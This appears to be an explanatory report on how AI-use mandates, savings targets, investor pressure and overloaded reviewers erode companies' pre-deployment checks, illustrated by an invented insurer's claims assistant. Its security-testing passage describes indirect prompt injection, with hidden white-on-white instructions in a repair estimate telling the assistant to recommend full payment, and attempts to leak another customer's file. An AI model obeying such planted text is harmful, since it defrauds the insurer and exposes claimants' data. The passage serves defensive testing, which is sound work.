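# How competitive pressure inside companies that deploy AI weakens the checks made before release

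## What does a company check before it puts an AI system to use?

A pre-deployment review is the set of checks a company makes on an AI system before putting it to use. It covers security, safety, privacy, legal compliance and accuracy. Insurers, banks, hospitals and retailers have reason to run these reviews because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody notices until a customer has lost money or a stranger has read a confidential file. But a careful review takes weeks, and companies often have reasons to hurry, such as a chief executive's order that every department adopt AI or a budget that already counts on the savings. This pressure can weaken a review even when nobody intends it to.

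### Why the developer's tests are not enough

A developer trains or builds an AI model or product. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. Some companies do both, but a deployer often buys its system from a developer. Testing the system again may then seem wasteful, because the developer has probably tried it on more cases than the deployer could assemble.

The developer tested the system in a different setting from the one where the company will use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, says in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not see. Measurements in a laboratory may also differ from the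 risks that emerge in real operation.

Much of what a company needs to check is specific to that company. A model that reads ordinary invoices well may misread one company's scanned forms from 1998, or a policy clause that only that company uses. The developer also cannot know which folders the system will be able to open at a given customer, or whether it will send e-mails or only suggest them, and the same error does very different harm depending on these permissions. A clerk with forty files to close by five o'clock may also read the system's answers less carefully than the developer's testers did.

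How the two sides should divide the work is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an announcement of findings from a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that some US agencies have used for AI since an executive order of autumn 2026.)

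### One review from start to finish

This section uses an invented insurer that sells home and car policies as its example. The insurer wants to buy an AI assistant that reads a claim file (the claimant's form, photographs, repair estimates, sometimes a doctor's report) and drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, with a letter giving the reasons. A claims handler reads the draft, changes it if necessary, and sends it. The vendor built the assistant on a language model that it rents from a larger AI company, so the tool has two developers. The timings and test results below are also invented. The timings are guesses at a reasonable pace for a fairly large company, and a simple tool would need less time.

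The review starts with an intake form, which the manager of the claims department fills in over an afternoon. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice to insurers facing questions from their regulators, gives a usable list of what to record: the system's outputs, how far it automates the work, whether anyone could regard the use as high-risk, the controls around it and the third parties involved. (The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate.) Writing this down can reveal that the system's purpose is unclear, for example when the manager describes a drafting aid but plans for handlers to approve its drafts in bulk. Without the form, the people who run the later checks may not know that the assistant exists.

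A risk officer then assigns the assistant a risk tier, which determines how much review it gets. This takes a few days, mostly waiting for a meeting. The claims department may well argue for a low tier, since the tool only drafts. It could cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, which gave its examiners a framework for AI in November 2026. In the OCC (2026) framework, the tier may depend more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. But the insurer's drafts are not internal, because they go out to customers as refusals. Insurance regulators have dealt with much the same argument. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), a life insurers' trade body wanted the regulators'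 evaluation tool to exclude algorithms that make no autonomous decisions, but the working group kept them in because they influence decisions. If the risk officer sets the tier too low, every later step will involve less review, even though everyone has followed the rules.

Purchasing and security staff next send the vendor a questionnaire and give it three weeks to answer. They ask where the vendor will store claim files, whether it will train on them, which underlying model the product uses, and how much notice the insurer will get before that model changes. According to the trade site Coverager, the NAIC's Model Bulletin, guidance on insurers' use of AI, discusses due diligence on vendors, testing, documentation, audit rights and monitoring.

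One weakness of a questionnaire is that the vendor answers it. NIST warns that a developer may measure risk differently from the deployer and may not be open about its methods. For example, a vendor might report that 96% of drafts were "acceptable", meaning well written, when the insurer needs to know how many reached the right decision. Still, an insurer that skips the questionnaire gives up a good deal of bargaining power, because audit rights and notice of changes are easier to obtain before signing the contract.

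While the vendor works on its answers, the privacy officer spends about two weeks tracing the personal data that the assistant would touch. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists things to check, including permissible use, retention, deletion, consent, the vendor's own use of the data and processing across borders. At the insurer, the privacy officer might find that the assistant sends whole files to the vendor, including medical reports that a letter about a dented car door doesn't need. If nobody checks, the insurer finds out after the files have left, and it cannot reliably get them back.

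The insurer's own security team, or a firm it hires, spends two weeks on the security test. Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. A dishonest claimant can therefore add an instruction to a repair estimate, in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to recommend full payment. The claims handler would not see it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The testers plant such instructions in invoices, photo captions and e-mail signatures. They also try to make the assistant copy details from another customer's file into a letter. Whether that second attack succeeds depends heavily on what the insurer has let the assistant open, so the vendor cannot rule it out for the insurer. Testers can draw on published catalogues of attacks; NIST (2026) released a draft of one for agentic systems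 (AI that takes actions as well as producing text) on 9 November. If the insurer skips the test, a dishonest claimant may be the first to try these attacks.

The test for accuracy and bias takes longest, about four weeks, and runs alongside the security work. The insurer's data analysts take 2,000 claims that handlers closed in the past two years, hide the outcomes, and have the assistant decide each one. Suppose it disagrees with the recorded decision in 160 of them. Some of these may be the original handlers' mistakes, so two senior handlers decide the 160 again without knowing which answer came from where. If they side with the assistant in 60 cases and against it in 100, the assistant has an error rate of at least 5% and the original handlers one of at least 3%. These rates are minimums because the method misses any claim that both got wrong in the same way. NIST notes that a system meant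 to support or replace human work needs a human baseline like this, and that a systematic one is difficult to produce.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of claim. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 claims came with translated documents, and the assistant got 14 of those wrong, an error rate of 14% against 4.5% for the rest. Allowing for chance, the true rate for translated claims is probably between 9% and 22%. The vendor could hardly have found this, because it does not have the claims. A smaller test would probably miss it too. With 200 claims, about ten would be translated, and there is a 58% chance that the analysts would see at most one error among them, too few to stand out. Even a larger test would not reveal unfairness copied from past decisions. If handlers used to treat some group unfairly, an assistant that does the same will agree with the old decisions and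 score well, so the analysts also have to compare outcomes between groups. An insurer that skips these checks learns its error rate from complaints, which leave out people who are wrongly refused and don't complain.

The head of claims and the chief risk officer then take a week to review the test results and decide whether to deploy the assistant. NIST's *Manage*, part of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, treats this decision as a formal step in which the company weighs risks against benefits. The security team will accept deployment if the assistant can open only the claim being handled, and the analysts will accept it if translated claims go straight to a human. At sign-off, one person confirms that both conditions are met and accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. Without this step, each team could believe that another had given the approval.

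The insurer releases the assistant in stages, starting with ten handlers who use it for eight weeks on small water-damage claims, supervised by the claims manager. This is the first real test of how handlers use it. By the third week, the insurer might find in the logs that handlers read each draft for twenty seconds and send nine in ten unchanged. In that case, the human check that everyone relied on at sign-off barely exists. A full release on the first day would have exposed every claimant to poorly checked drafts.

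Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, and the analysts spend a day or two on it each month. They rerun a fixed set of old claims and read a sample of new decisions to see what has changed since the review. The vendor may have replaced the underlying model, a storm may have brought in claims unlike those in the test, or the insurer may have rewritten a policy. If the analysts stop, the test results on file will gradually become out of date.

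Even with some steps overlapping, it takes nine weeks before a real claimant receives a letter the assistant drafted, and seventeen before every handler can use the assistant.

### What the published frameworks ask for

Several organizations publish guidance that covers the same steps, which the insurer could draw on. This guidance is separate from the binding legal duties that some deployers have.

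NIST's framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. Version 1.0, from January 2023, is still the published text in late 2026, but NIST is revising it. According to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks for an inventory of AI systems, an early go/no-go decision once the company understands the context of use, and tests under conditions similar to deployment. It also asks that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A companion document from July 2024 covers generative AI, which produces text or images.

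ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. Its final draft included clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment (deciding what to do about a risk) and assessing a system's impact, according to a table in which NIST matches its own framework to the draft. Outside auditors can certify a company against the standard. A certificate is stronger evidence that the company has a review procedure than that it reviewed any particular assistant well.

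Banks have been checking models the longest, because they have relied on statistical models for credit and trading for decades. Much writing on AI governance still relies on SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter that three federal bank regulators replaced on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what else they rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, though regulators may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

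The new guidance keeps the most useful idea in the field, "effective challenge", by which the regulators mean critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They say these experts need the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A reviewer can easily have some of these without the others. An analyst at the insurer who reports to the head of claims may fully understand the assistant but hesitate to write that its release should be delayed. An outside consultant will write that, but the head of claims may file the report without reading it.

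The regulators say that validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. They allow exceptions, such as "an urgent business need", so even in banking a company can start using a model before the checks are finished. In that case, they describe it as sound practice to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to set controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

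None of this formally covers the insurer's kind of tool, even at a bank. The Federal Reserve text excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but expects banks to choose suitable controls themselves. The OCC's November framework partly fills that gap, but it is written for examiners and, as Morrison Foerster point out, it too creates no enforceable requirements. The insurer would look first to the NAIC, whose Model Bulletin of December 2023 is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. State regulators now also have the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a common set of questions about insurers' AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes it as a way to gather evidence, without giving a rating or certificate.

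### Four forms of erosion

Because so little of this is binding, a review is often judged against the company's own rule for that risk tier. A short review of a low-risk tool meets that rule and is not a sign of erosion. Erosion means the company checks less than its rule requires or loosens the rule to fit a deadline. An observer can look for four changes.

A weakened check is easiest to spot when a step has been skipped. The insurer's file, for example, has a privacy assessment and an accuracy report but no security test. A shortened step is harder to spot because the file still contains a document for it. The observer has to read the dates and the sample size, and notice that the analysts tested 200 claims when the rule called for 2,000.

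In the case where a finding is overruled, the analysts reported the 14% error rate and the head of claims released the assistant for translated claims anyway. Sign-off exists partly to let executives accept risks, so the observer needs to see whether anyone recorded a reason, a fix or a limit on use.

The last form is a system that nobody submits for review. Handlers paste claim files into a public chatbot, or an update adds a drafting button to the insurer's existing claims software and people start using it. Without an intake form, the system is never assigned a tier or tested, so there is no finding to overrule. The review files would all be in order, so to find the system somebody would have to compare the inventory with invoices, network logs and what handlers have open on their screens.

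## Where does the pressure to deploy quickly come from?

Staff who start using an AI system before it has been fully checked are often doing what their company asked for. At an insurer, for example, the chief executive may have ordered the deployment, the savings may already be in the budget, and the board may want to know why a rival moved first. That rival may have moved only because a third insurer did. These pressures often occur together, but a company can remove one and leave the others in place, so it needs to know which ones it faces.

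### Orders to use AI

An AI mandate is an order from top management for staff or departments to adopt AI, often with a usage target. One of the best-known came from the e-commerce company Shopify, whose chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published an internal memo in April 2025. He wrote that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone", himself included. Staff were to work mainly with AI in the prototype phase of every project, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Teams that wanted more staff first had to show why AI could not do the work.

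The memo contains nothing about security, legal or safety checks. This is weak evidence of what Shopify did, because a company can keep its review rules in other documents, and Lütke listed tools that the company had already set up for its developers. But an employee who read only the memo would expect to be asked how they used AI, but not whether anyone had checked the tool.

*Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI* reproduces a similar e-mail that Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company, sent on 28 April 2025. He said Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, consider AI use in hiring and appraisals, and approve new posts only where a team could not automate more of its work. He also did not mention review, and he was franker than Lütke about how speed could affect quality, writing that he preferred "occasional small hits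 on quality" to moving slowly. In a language lesson, a small hit on quality might be a clumsy sentence, but an insurer that made the same trade-off in claims handling would be accepting that some claims would be wrongly refused.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, set a much tighter deadline. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Armstrong's account. After hearing that it might take quarters to get engineers onto two AI coding assistants, he told all of them to sign up by the end of the week. He met those who hadn't on a Saturday and fired those without a good reason. He also wanted AI to write half of the company's code by the end of the quarter, up from about a third. Armstrong promised training before daily use but did not mention a review. Coinbase had already bought the licences, so its security team may have checked the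 tools by then. He did not say how much of the slower timetable was for training and how much was for checks.

By 2026, large companies were counting AI use in performance reviews. Meta both develops and deploys AI, since its own staff work with AI tools. In November 2025 its head of people told employees that the company would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). A Meta engineering manager later told Orosz (*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, 2026) that managers looked at how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) each engineer used. A high or low count meant little alone, but an engineer with low impact and low usage now looked like a clear low performer.

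Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 staff, told senior managers in February 2026 that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, and it began recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) also quotes two people familiar with the change who called some of the tools "broken slop generators". Log-in counts don't measure whether the tools work well. Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries, perhaps because of labour law. Cornelißen's *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (2026) explains that employers in Germany need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology suited to monitoring employees.

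Other employers, including KPMG and Ring, have tied AI use to pay or advancement, according to Fortune (2026). The marketing software company Omnisend gives its best AI users a raise of 2% to 4%. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) lists its criteria as the time and money saved, the tangible results, and how widely colleagues adopt the workflow. An employee who finds a fault and holds a workflow back for a month would probably score worse on all of these. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved. This removes part of the incentive to release a workflow before its faults are fixed.

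Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured the effect of a mandate to use AI at a Chinese medical-device company. The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated failures. The order did bring in new users, as another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April. But 95% of users submitted no more than 220 queries, and 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

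Headquarters halved the target in July 2025. Some branches switched at once while others kept enforcing the old target, which let the researchers compare them. Under the lower target, staff submitted 30% fewer queries, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The branches did not switch at random, so other differences between them could explain part of these results, although sales had followed similar trends before the change. The researchers did not study pre-deployment review, but if people type pointless questions to avoid a small fine, a department head whose promotion depends on AI use has a strong reason to start using a tool before the privacy officer has finished reviewing it.

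Several companies have since dropped or loosened their usage targets. Von Ahn ended the practice at Duolingo by April 2026, saying the company had been pushing something that "in some cases did not fit". Meta followed in September. Its new guidance lets employees reach their results by "AI or other means", WIRED reported, though a spokesperson said Meta had always judged people on their contributions. Amazon closed its internal leaderboard but kept AI metrics in its guideline for engineers, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026).

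Cost seems to have driven much of this retreat. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) links the new incentives to rising bills, and Cornelißen describes a June memo at Meta that warned of internal AI costs in the billions. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has limited what its engineers can spend on AI. "Tokenmaxxing" means running up AI use to look good in company statistics. A spending limit reduces waste and may remove one reason to start using a tool early, but it does not give reviewers more time.

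### Savings promised before the tools work

An efficiency target is a saving in cost, headcount or time that management requires from AI. It can put more pressure on a review than a usage target does. Staff can meet a usage target with a chatbot the company has already approved, but the insurer cannot save a handler's salary until the claims assistant is working on real claims.

The headcount rules at Shopify and Duolingo restricted new posts but left existing employees in place. Accenture went further in September 2025, announcing an $865 million restructuring after cutting its workforce by more than 11,000 in three months. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, described "exiting on a compressed timeline" people whom the firm could not retrain (The Irish Times, *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI*, 2025). She told analysts to expect savings of more than $1 billion,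 according to Fortune (2025), and also said total headcount would grow in 2026. Demand for consulting was weak at the time, so AI probably explains only part of the restructuring.

Coinbase announced in May 2026 that it would cut 14% of its staff, just under 700 people. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave a crypto downturn as one reason, but *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that his main aim was a flatter company built around AI. Armstrong said he had seen engineers finish in days what used to take a team weeks, so he had some evidence that the tools speed up work. His plan includes one-person teams, each directing AI agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers. In such a team, the person who wants the release may also be the only one who knows the work well enough to question it.

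Some of these announcements may have little to do with AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for unrelated layoffs. Aleksandar Tomic, an associate dean at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that companies might do this because investors dislike layoffs caused by business problems, whereas a company's share price rises when it says it is gaining efficiency.

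Even a false explanation for job cuts can put pressure on a review. Suppose the insurer tells investors that AI will replace forty claims handlers, and the forty leave in June. A four-week accuracy test that would have been a minor inconvenience before they left now causes claims to pile up until it ends, and the head of claims can point to customers who are waiting.

Companies sometimes respond to evidence that AI tools are not ready. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and was preparing another large round, but called it off as AI-linked software bugs increased and agents improved more slowly than it had expected, according to a Reuters report cited by WIRED. The cancelled round would have covered up to 60% of staff in some areas, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*. Meta still employed the people it had planned to cut, whereas Ford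 had to hire back experienced engineers to work alongside its AI tools, according to Fortune (2026).

### Boards and investors

The executives who set these targets answer to boards and investors. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. IBM's *2025 CEO study* (2025) reports that in the UK and Ireland, 66% felt they had to take more risks than their rivals.

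Yet only 37% of the whole group thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". So at least 27% invest early for fear of falling behind without agreeing that speed is worth the errors. That is moderately good news for pre-release review, because a company can buy early without releasing early. The insurer could sign a contract in January and still test the assistant until May.

IBM also sells AI systems and consulting, so it had an interest in encouraging the fear that its study measured. In the study's foreword, IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data "are making a conscious business decision not to compete".

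A year later, the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior leaders in ten industries, who named competitors' moves as the biggest external pressure to adopt AI. According to its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had set no expectations for AI governance and 46% had not made AI risk part of their regular oversight. Such a board will probably ask its chief executive what the money has achieved, but may not ask about testing.

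These figures are probably rough, because only 13 of the 950 respondents were chief executives or managing partners. About 700 worked in operations or finance and may not know what their board has asked for. Grant Thornton also sells advice to companies with this problem.

Investors may press hardest on a company that is already struggling. Accenture's share price had fallen by 42% in the year before news of its log-in tracking came out. The fall may not have caused the tracking, but a firm that sells advice on AI has good reason to show investors that its own senior staff use AI.

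### Copying other companies

Executives can feel that they are falling behind even when no rival is ahead. Lütke's memo describes Shopify as a "red queen race", after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay where she is. He measured employees against the company's own growth of 20% to 40% a year and named no competitor.

One explanation comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike even when the changes do not make them more efficient. Some of this similarity comes from pressure by governments and other organisations they depend on, and some from managers who share the same professional training. The rest comes from imitation. When managers understand a technology poorly, or cannot say what they want from it, they copy an organisation that looks successful. This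 saves them the work of finding their own answer, and may also protect them from blame, since boards rarely dismiss an executive for doing what the whole industry did.

The memos of spring 2025 fit this account fairly well. Von Ahn's e-mail came soon after Lütke's and used nearly the same rule for new jobs, and Fortune noted at the time that Duolingo was following Uber and Shopify. But the companies had access to the same new tools in those months, so they could have reached similar policies independently.

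Imitating rivals can weaken reviews because companies can copy only what they see. Memos, product launches and job cuts are public, but an accuracy test, or a finding that delayed a release by six weeks, usually stays inside the company. When a rival announces an AI claims assistant, an insurer cannot tell whether the rival checked it for two weeks or seventeen. If the insurer assumes two, it may shorten its own review to match a rival that did not rush. If every insurer then launches in the same quarter, none wins customers by being first, and all have released a poorly checked assistant.

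Companies also copy each other's restraint. When Microsoft limited its engineers' spending on AI, 404 Media described it as one of the last major companies to do so.

### When haste pays: two insurers

Sometimes a slower company really would lose customers. Two companies can then both have good reason to rush, even though both would be better off if neither did. A simple game-theory model shows when this happens.

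Insurers A and B are each about to release a claims assistant, and each chooses a full review or a short one. If only one chooses the short review, it launches first and takes *g* from its rival. If both choose the same review, neither gains on the other. An insurer that chooses the short review also lets more faults through, and the extra faults cost that insurer *d* on average.

If B reviews fully, A gets 0 from a full review and *g* − *d* from a short one. If B rushes, A gets −*g* from a full review and −*d* from a short one. Either way, the short review leaves A better off by *g* − *d*, so A should rush exactly when *g* exceeds *d*. The same is true for B.

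*d* depends on how much of the harm the insurer pays for. Suppose *g* is $5 million and the faults from one short review do $10 million of harm in total. Part of this falls on customers, such as those whose claims the assistant wrongly refuses or whose medical reports it leaks. If the insurer bears 30% of the harm, *d* is $3 million. If it bears 60%, perhaps because courts hold it liable more often, *d* is $6 million. Each cell below gives A's result first and then B's, in millions of dollars.

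| Choices | In general | Insurer bears 30% (*d* = 3) | Insurer bears 60% (*d* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both review fully | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A rushes | *g* − *d*, −*g* | 2, −5 | −1, −5 |
| Both rush | −*d*, −*d* | −3, −3 | −6, −6 |

If each insurer bears 30% of the harm it causes by rushing, both rush and end at −3, although both could have had 0 by reviewing fully. Customers and other outsiders bear a further 14 in total. At 60%, an insurer that rushes alone loses 1, so both review fully. The change comes at 50%, where an insurer's share of the harm equals the 5 it could take from its rival.

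An efficiency target can lead insurers to rush again. Suppose that a short review also saves each insurer 2, because the assistant starts cutting costs sooner. An insurer gets this saving whatever its rival does, so rushing is now worthwhile when *g* + 2 exceeds *d*. If each insurer bears 60% of the harm, *g* + 2 is 7 and *d* is 6, so both rush and end at −4.

Executives also have to estimate *g*, and they can get it wrong. If launching first would gain an insurer only 1 but both boards believe it would gain 5, both insurers rush at *d* = 3, even though the actual gain would not cover the cost of each insurer's own faults.

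*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different race, in which AI developers skimp on safety to be first to build a very powerful AI, the winner takes the whole prize, and a disaster harms everyone. The two insurers, in contrast, are competing for some customers for a limited time, and a fault in A's assistant mostly hurts A and its customers, so B can survive it and learn from it.

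### Do early deployers gain?

Many companies act as if *g* were large. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* attributes usage targets to competition for an early-mover advantage that might later bring market share. There is little evidence that deployers gain this advantage.

Grant Thornton found that 58% of organisations that had fully integrated AI reported AI-driven revenue growth, against 15% of those still running pilots. It describes these as the same organisations at different stages, but it surveyed them only once, so it could not have observed any of them moving from one stage to the next. Companies that were already doing well may have had more money to spend on AI. The figure also compares companies by how far they had integrated AI, not by how early they started. Of the fully integrated organisations, 74% were very confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within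 90 days, against 7% of those running pilots. Taken at face value, this is evidence against shortening the review before release.

The chief executives in IBM's survey said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and that only 16% had spread across the whole company. AI has improved a lot since early 2025, so the share that deliver the expected return may well be higher now. But even high returns would not show that the first company to deploy earns more than those that deploy later.

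When von Ahn told Duolingo's staff that waiting was the worst thing they could do, he had in mind the company's early bet on mobile phones in 2012. Duolingo went on to win Apple's iPhone App of the Year in 2013. Early movers do sometimes win, but that bet shaped a product that customers could see and choose. A claims assistant mostly changes work inside the company, and a rival can often buy the same one from the same vendor a few months later, so any lead may be short.

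Evidence on individual employees is hard to interpret too. Orosz reports that Uber's heaviest AI users submit 52% more code changes than colleagues who use it less, but he notes that Uber did not mention quality. The heaviest users might also be keen engineers who would have submitted more changes without AI. At the medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied, sales rose when the required amount of AI use fell.

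A better test would track similar companies that deployed the same kind of tool at different times, measuring their market share and the cost of the tool's faults over several years. Without such a test, an executive who warns that a six-week delay will lose the market is mostly guessing at *g*. The insurer can at least estimate part of *d*, because its analysts have found that the assistant gets 14% of translated claims wrong.

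## How does pressure shorten a review?

Executives often ask every department for AI projects, which sends more systems to review while the promised turnaround stays the same. Reviewers then have to leave something out, even though executives rarely tell them to check less.

### More requests for the same team

Suppose the insurer's security team has 400 hours a month for testing new AI systems and spends 40 hours on each, so it can clear 10 a month. If requests arrive at random, reviews vary in length and the team handles them one at a time, the simplest standard model of a queue gives the average time from request to result:

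time in months = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in systems per month. With 8 requests a month, a result takes half a month on average, and the team has an average of four open requests. With 9.5 requests a month, a result takes two months and the team has 19 open requests. Departments wait four times as long after a 19% increase in requests because a team that is busy 95% of the time has almost no spare hours to catch up after a difficult review. The formula overstates the wait if reviews are all the same length. If each took exactly 40 hours, the average wait would rise from 0.3 months to just over one month, which is still more than triple.

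At 12 requests a month, the team falls behind by two systems every month. After a year, about 24 systems are waiting, and a new request waits more than two months before anyone opens it.

Management may instead hold the team to the half-month turnaround. The team then needs capacity for two more reviews a month than it receives. With 12 requests a month, it needs capacity for 14, which leaves about 29 hours for each review. With 16 requests, it needs capacity for 18, which leaves about 22 hours. Reviews get shorter because management insists on a turnaround it had already promised, even though no one has decided to lower the standard.

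Most of the lost time probably comes out of testing. If setup, meetings and writing the report take a fixed 15 of the 40 hours, the hours left for attacking the system fall from 25 to about 14, and then to 7. The testers might still hide an instruction in an invoice but stop trying photo captions and e-mail signatures, and their report would look much the same.

To keep 40-hour reviews and the half-month turnaround, the team would need 560 hours a month for 12 requests and 720 for 16. It would have to hire roughly one extra tester in the first case and two in the second, far fewer than the forty claims handlers whose salaries the insurer might hope to save. But under a hiring rule like Shopify's, the team would first have to show that AI could not do the testers' work.

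### What happened to code reviewers

Software companies log the reviews of their programmers' work, so they can measure what happens when AI adds to a reviewer's load. A programmer who wants to change the company's code submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads the proposed change before it goes into the product. Like a pre-deployment review, this code review depends on people having time to read. It is narrower, though, and engineers can often undo a bad change, whereas an insurer can't take back a letter it has sent.

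In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey about the future of code review, many developers expected AI to give them more code to check, and one foresaw "an overwhelming amount of reading".

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed, and gave them a year. They did it in about ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

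The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

If the percentages and the volume start from the same baseline, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total as before, so they had not become lazy, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

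He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same code repository than a new feature. Much of this code may never have needed a careful human reading, or its faults may take longer to appear. These measures miss security holes and code that gradually becomes hard to maintain. The data come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and can't show which explanation is right.

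Individual reviewers describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. They asked how often reviewers ran into various problems and whether these had become more or less common since programmers began writing code with AI.

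| Problem | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". The last row of the table shows that some things improved, perhaps because AI tools write fuller descriptions. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

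AI also made a fairly safe shortcut riskier. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code quickly and an intern's closely. Now they often can't tell whether the colleague has read the code they submit, and one developer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey of reviewers, found that 61% saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, and 26% as a major one. The insurer's risk officer would have similar trouble if a claims manager let a chatbot fill in the intake form.

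Adding an AI reviewer does not seem to be enough for reviewers to keep up. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster, yet those who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This may be because the busiest reviewers turned to AI first. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared project maintainers before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer, with maintainers who did not yet have it as a control group. After it arrived, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with 14% more comments on each.

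### Ways around a full review

A department facing a two-month wait for review will look for a shorter route, and an overloaded reviewer may be glad to allow it. Sometimes nobody submits the system for review, as can happen when a vendor adds a feature to existing software. A department can also submit a system and still avoid most of the review.

The claims department could get a lighter review by calling its launch a pilot. Companies sensibly check pilots less, because a real pilot is small and has an end date. Suppose ten handlers each use the assistant for 40 letters a week over eight weeks. At an error rate of 5%, 160 of those letters would contain a wrong decision. If the department gave the assistant to all 300 handlers and still called it a pilot, 4,800 letters would be wrong over the same period, after the same light check. By the time anyone proposed a full review, the handlers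 would be used to the tool, and a reviewer who rejected it would have to take it away from them.

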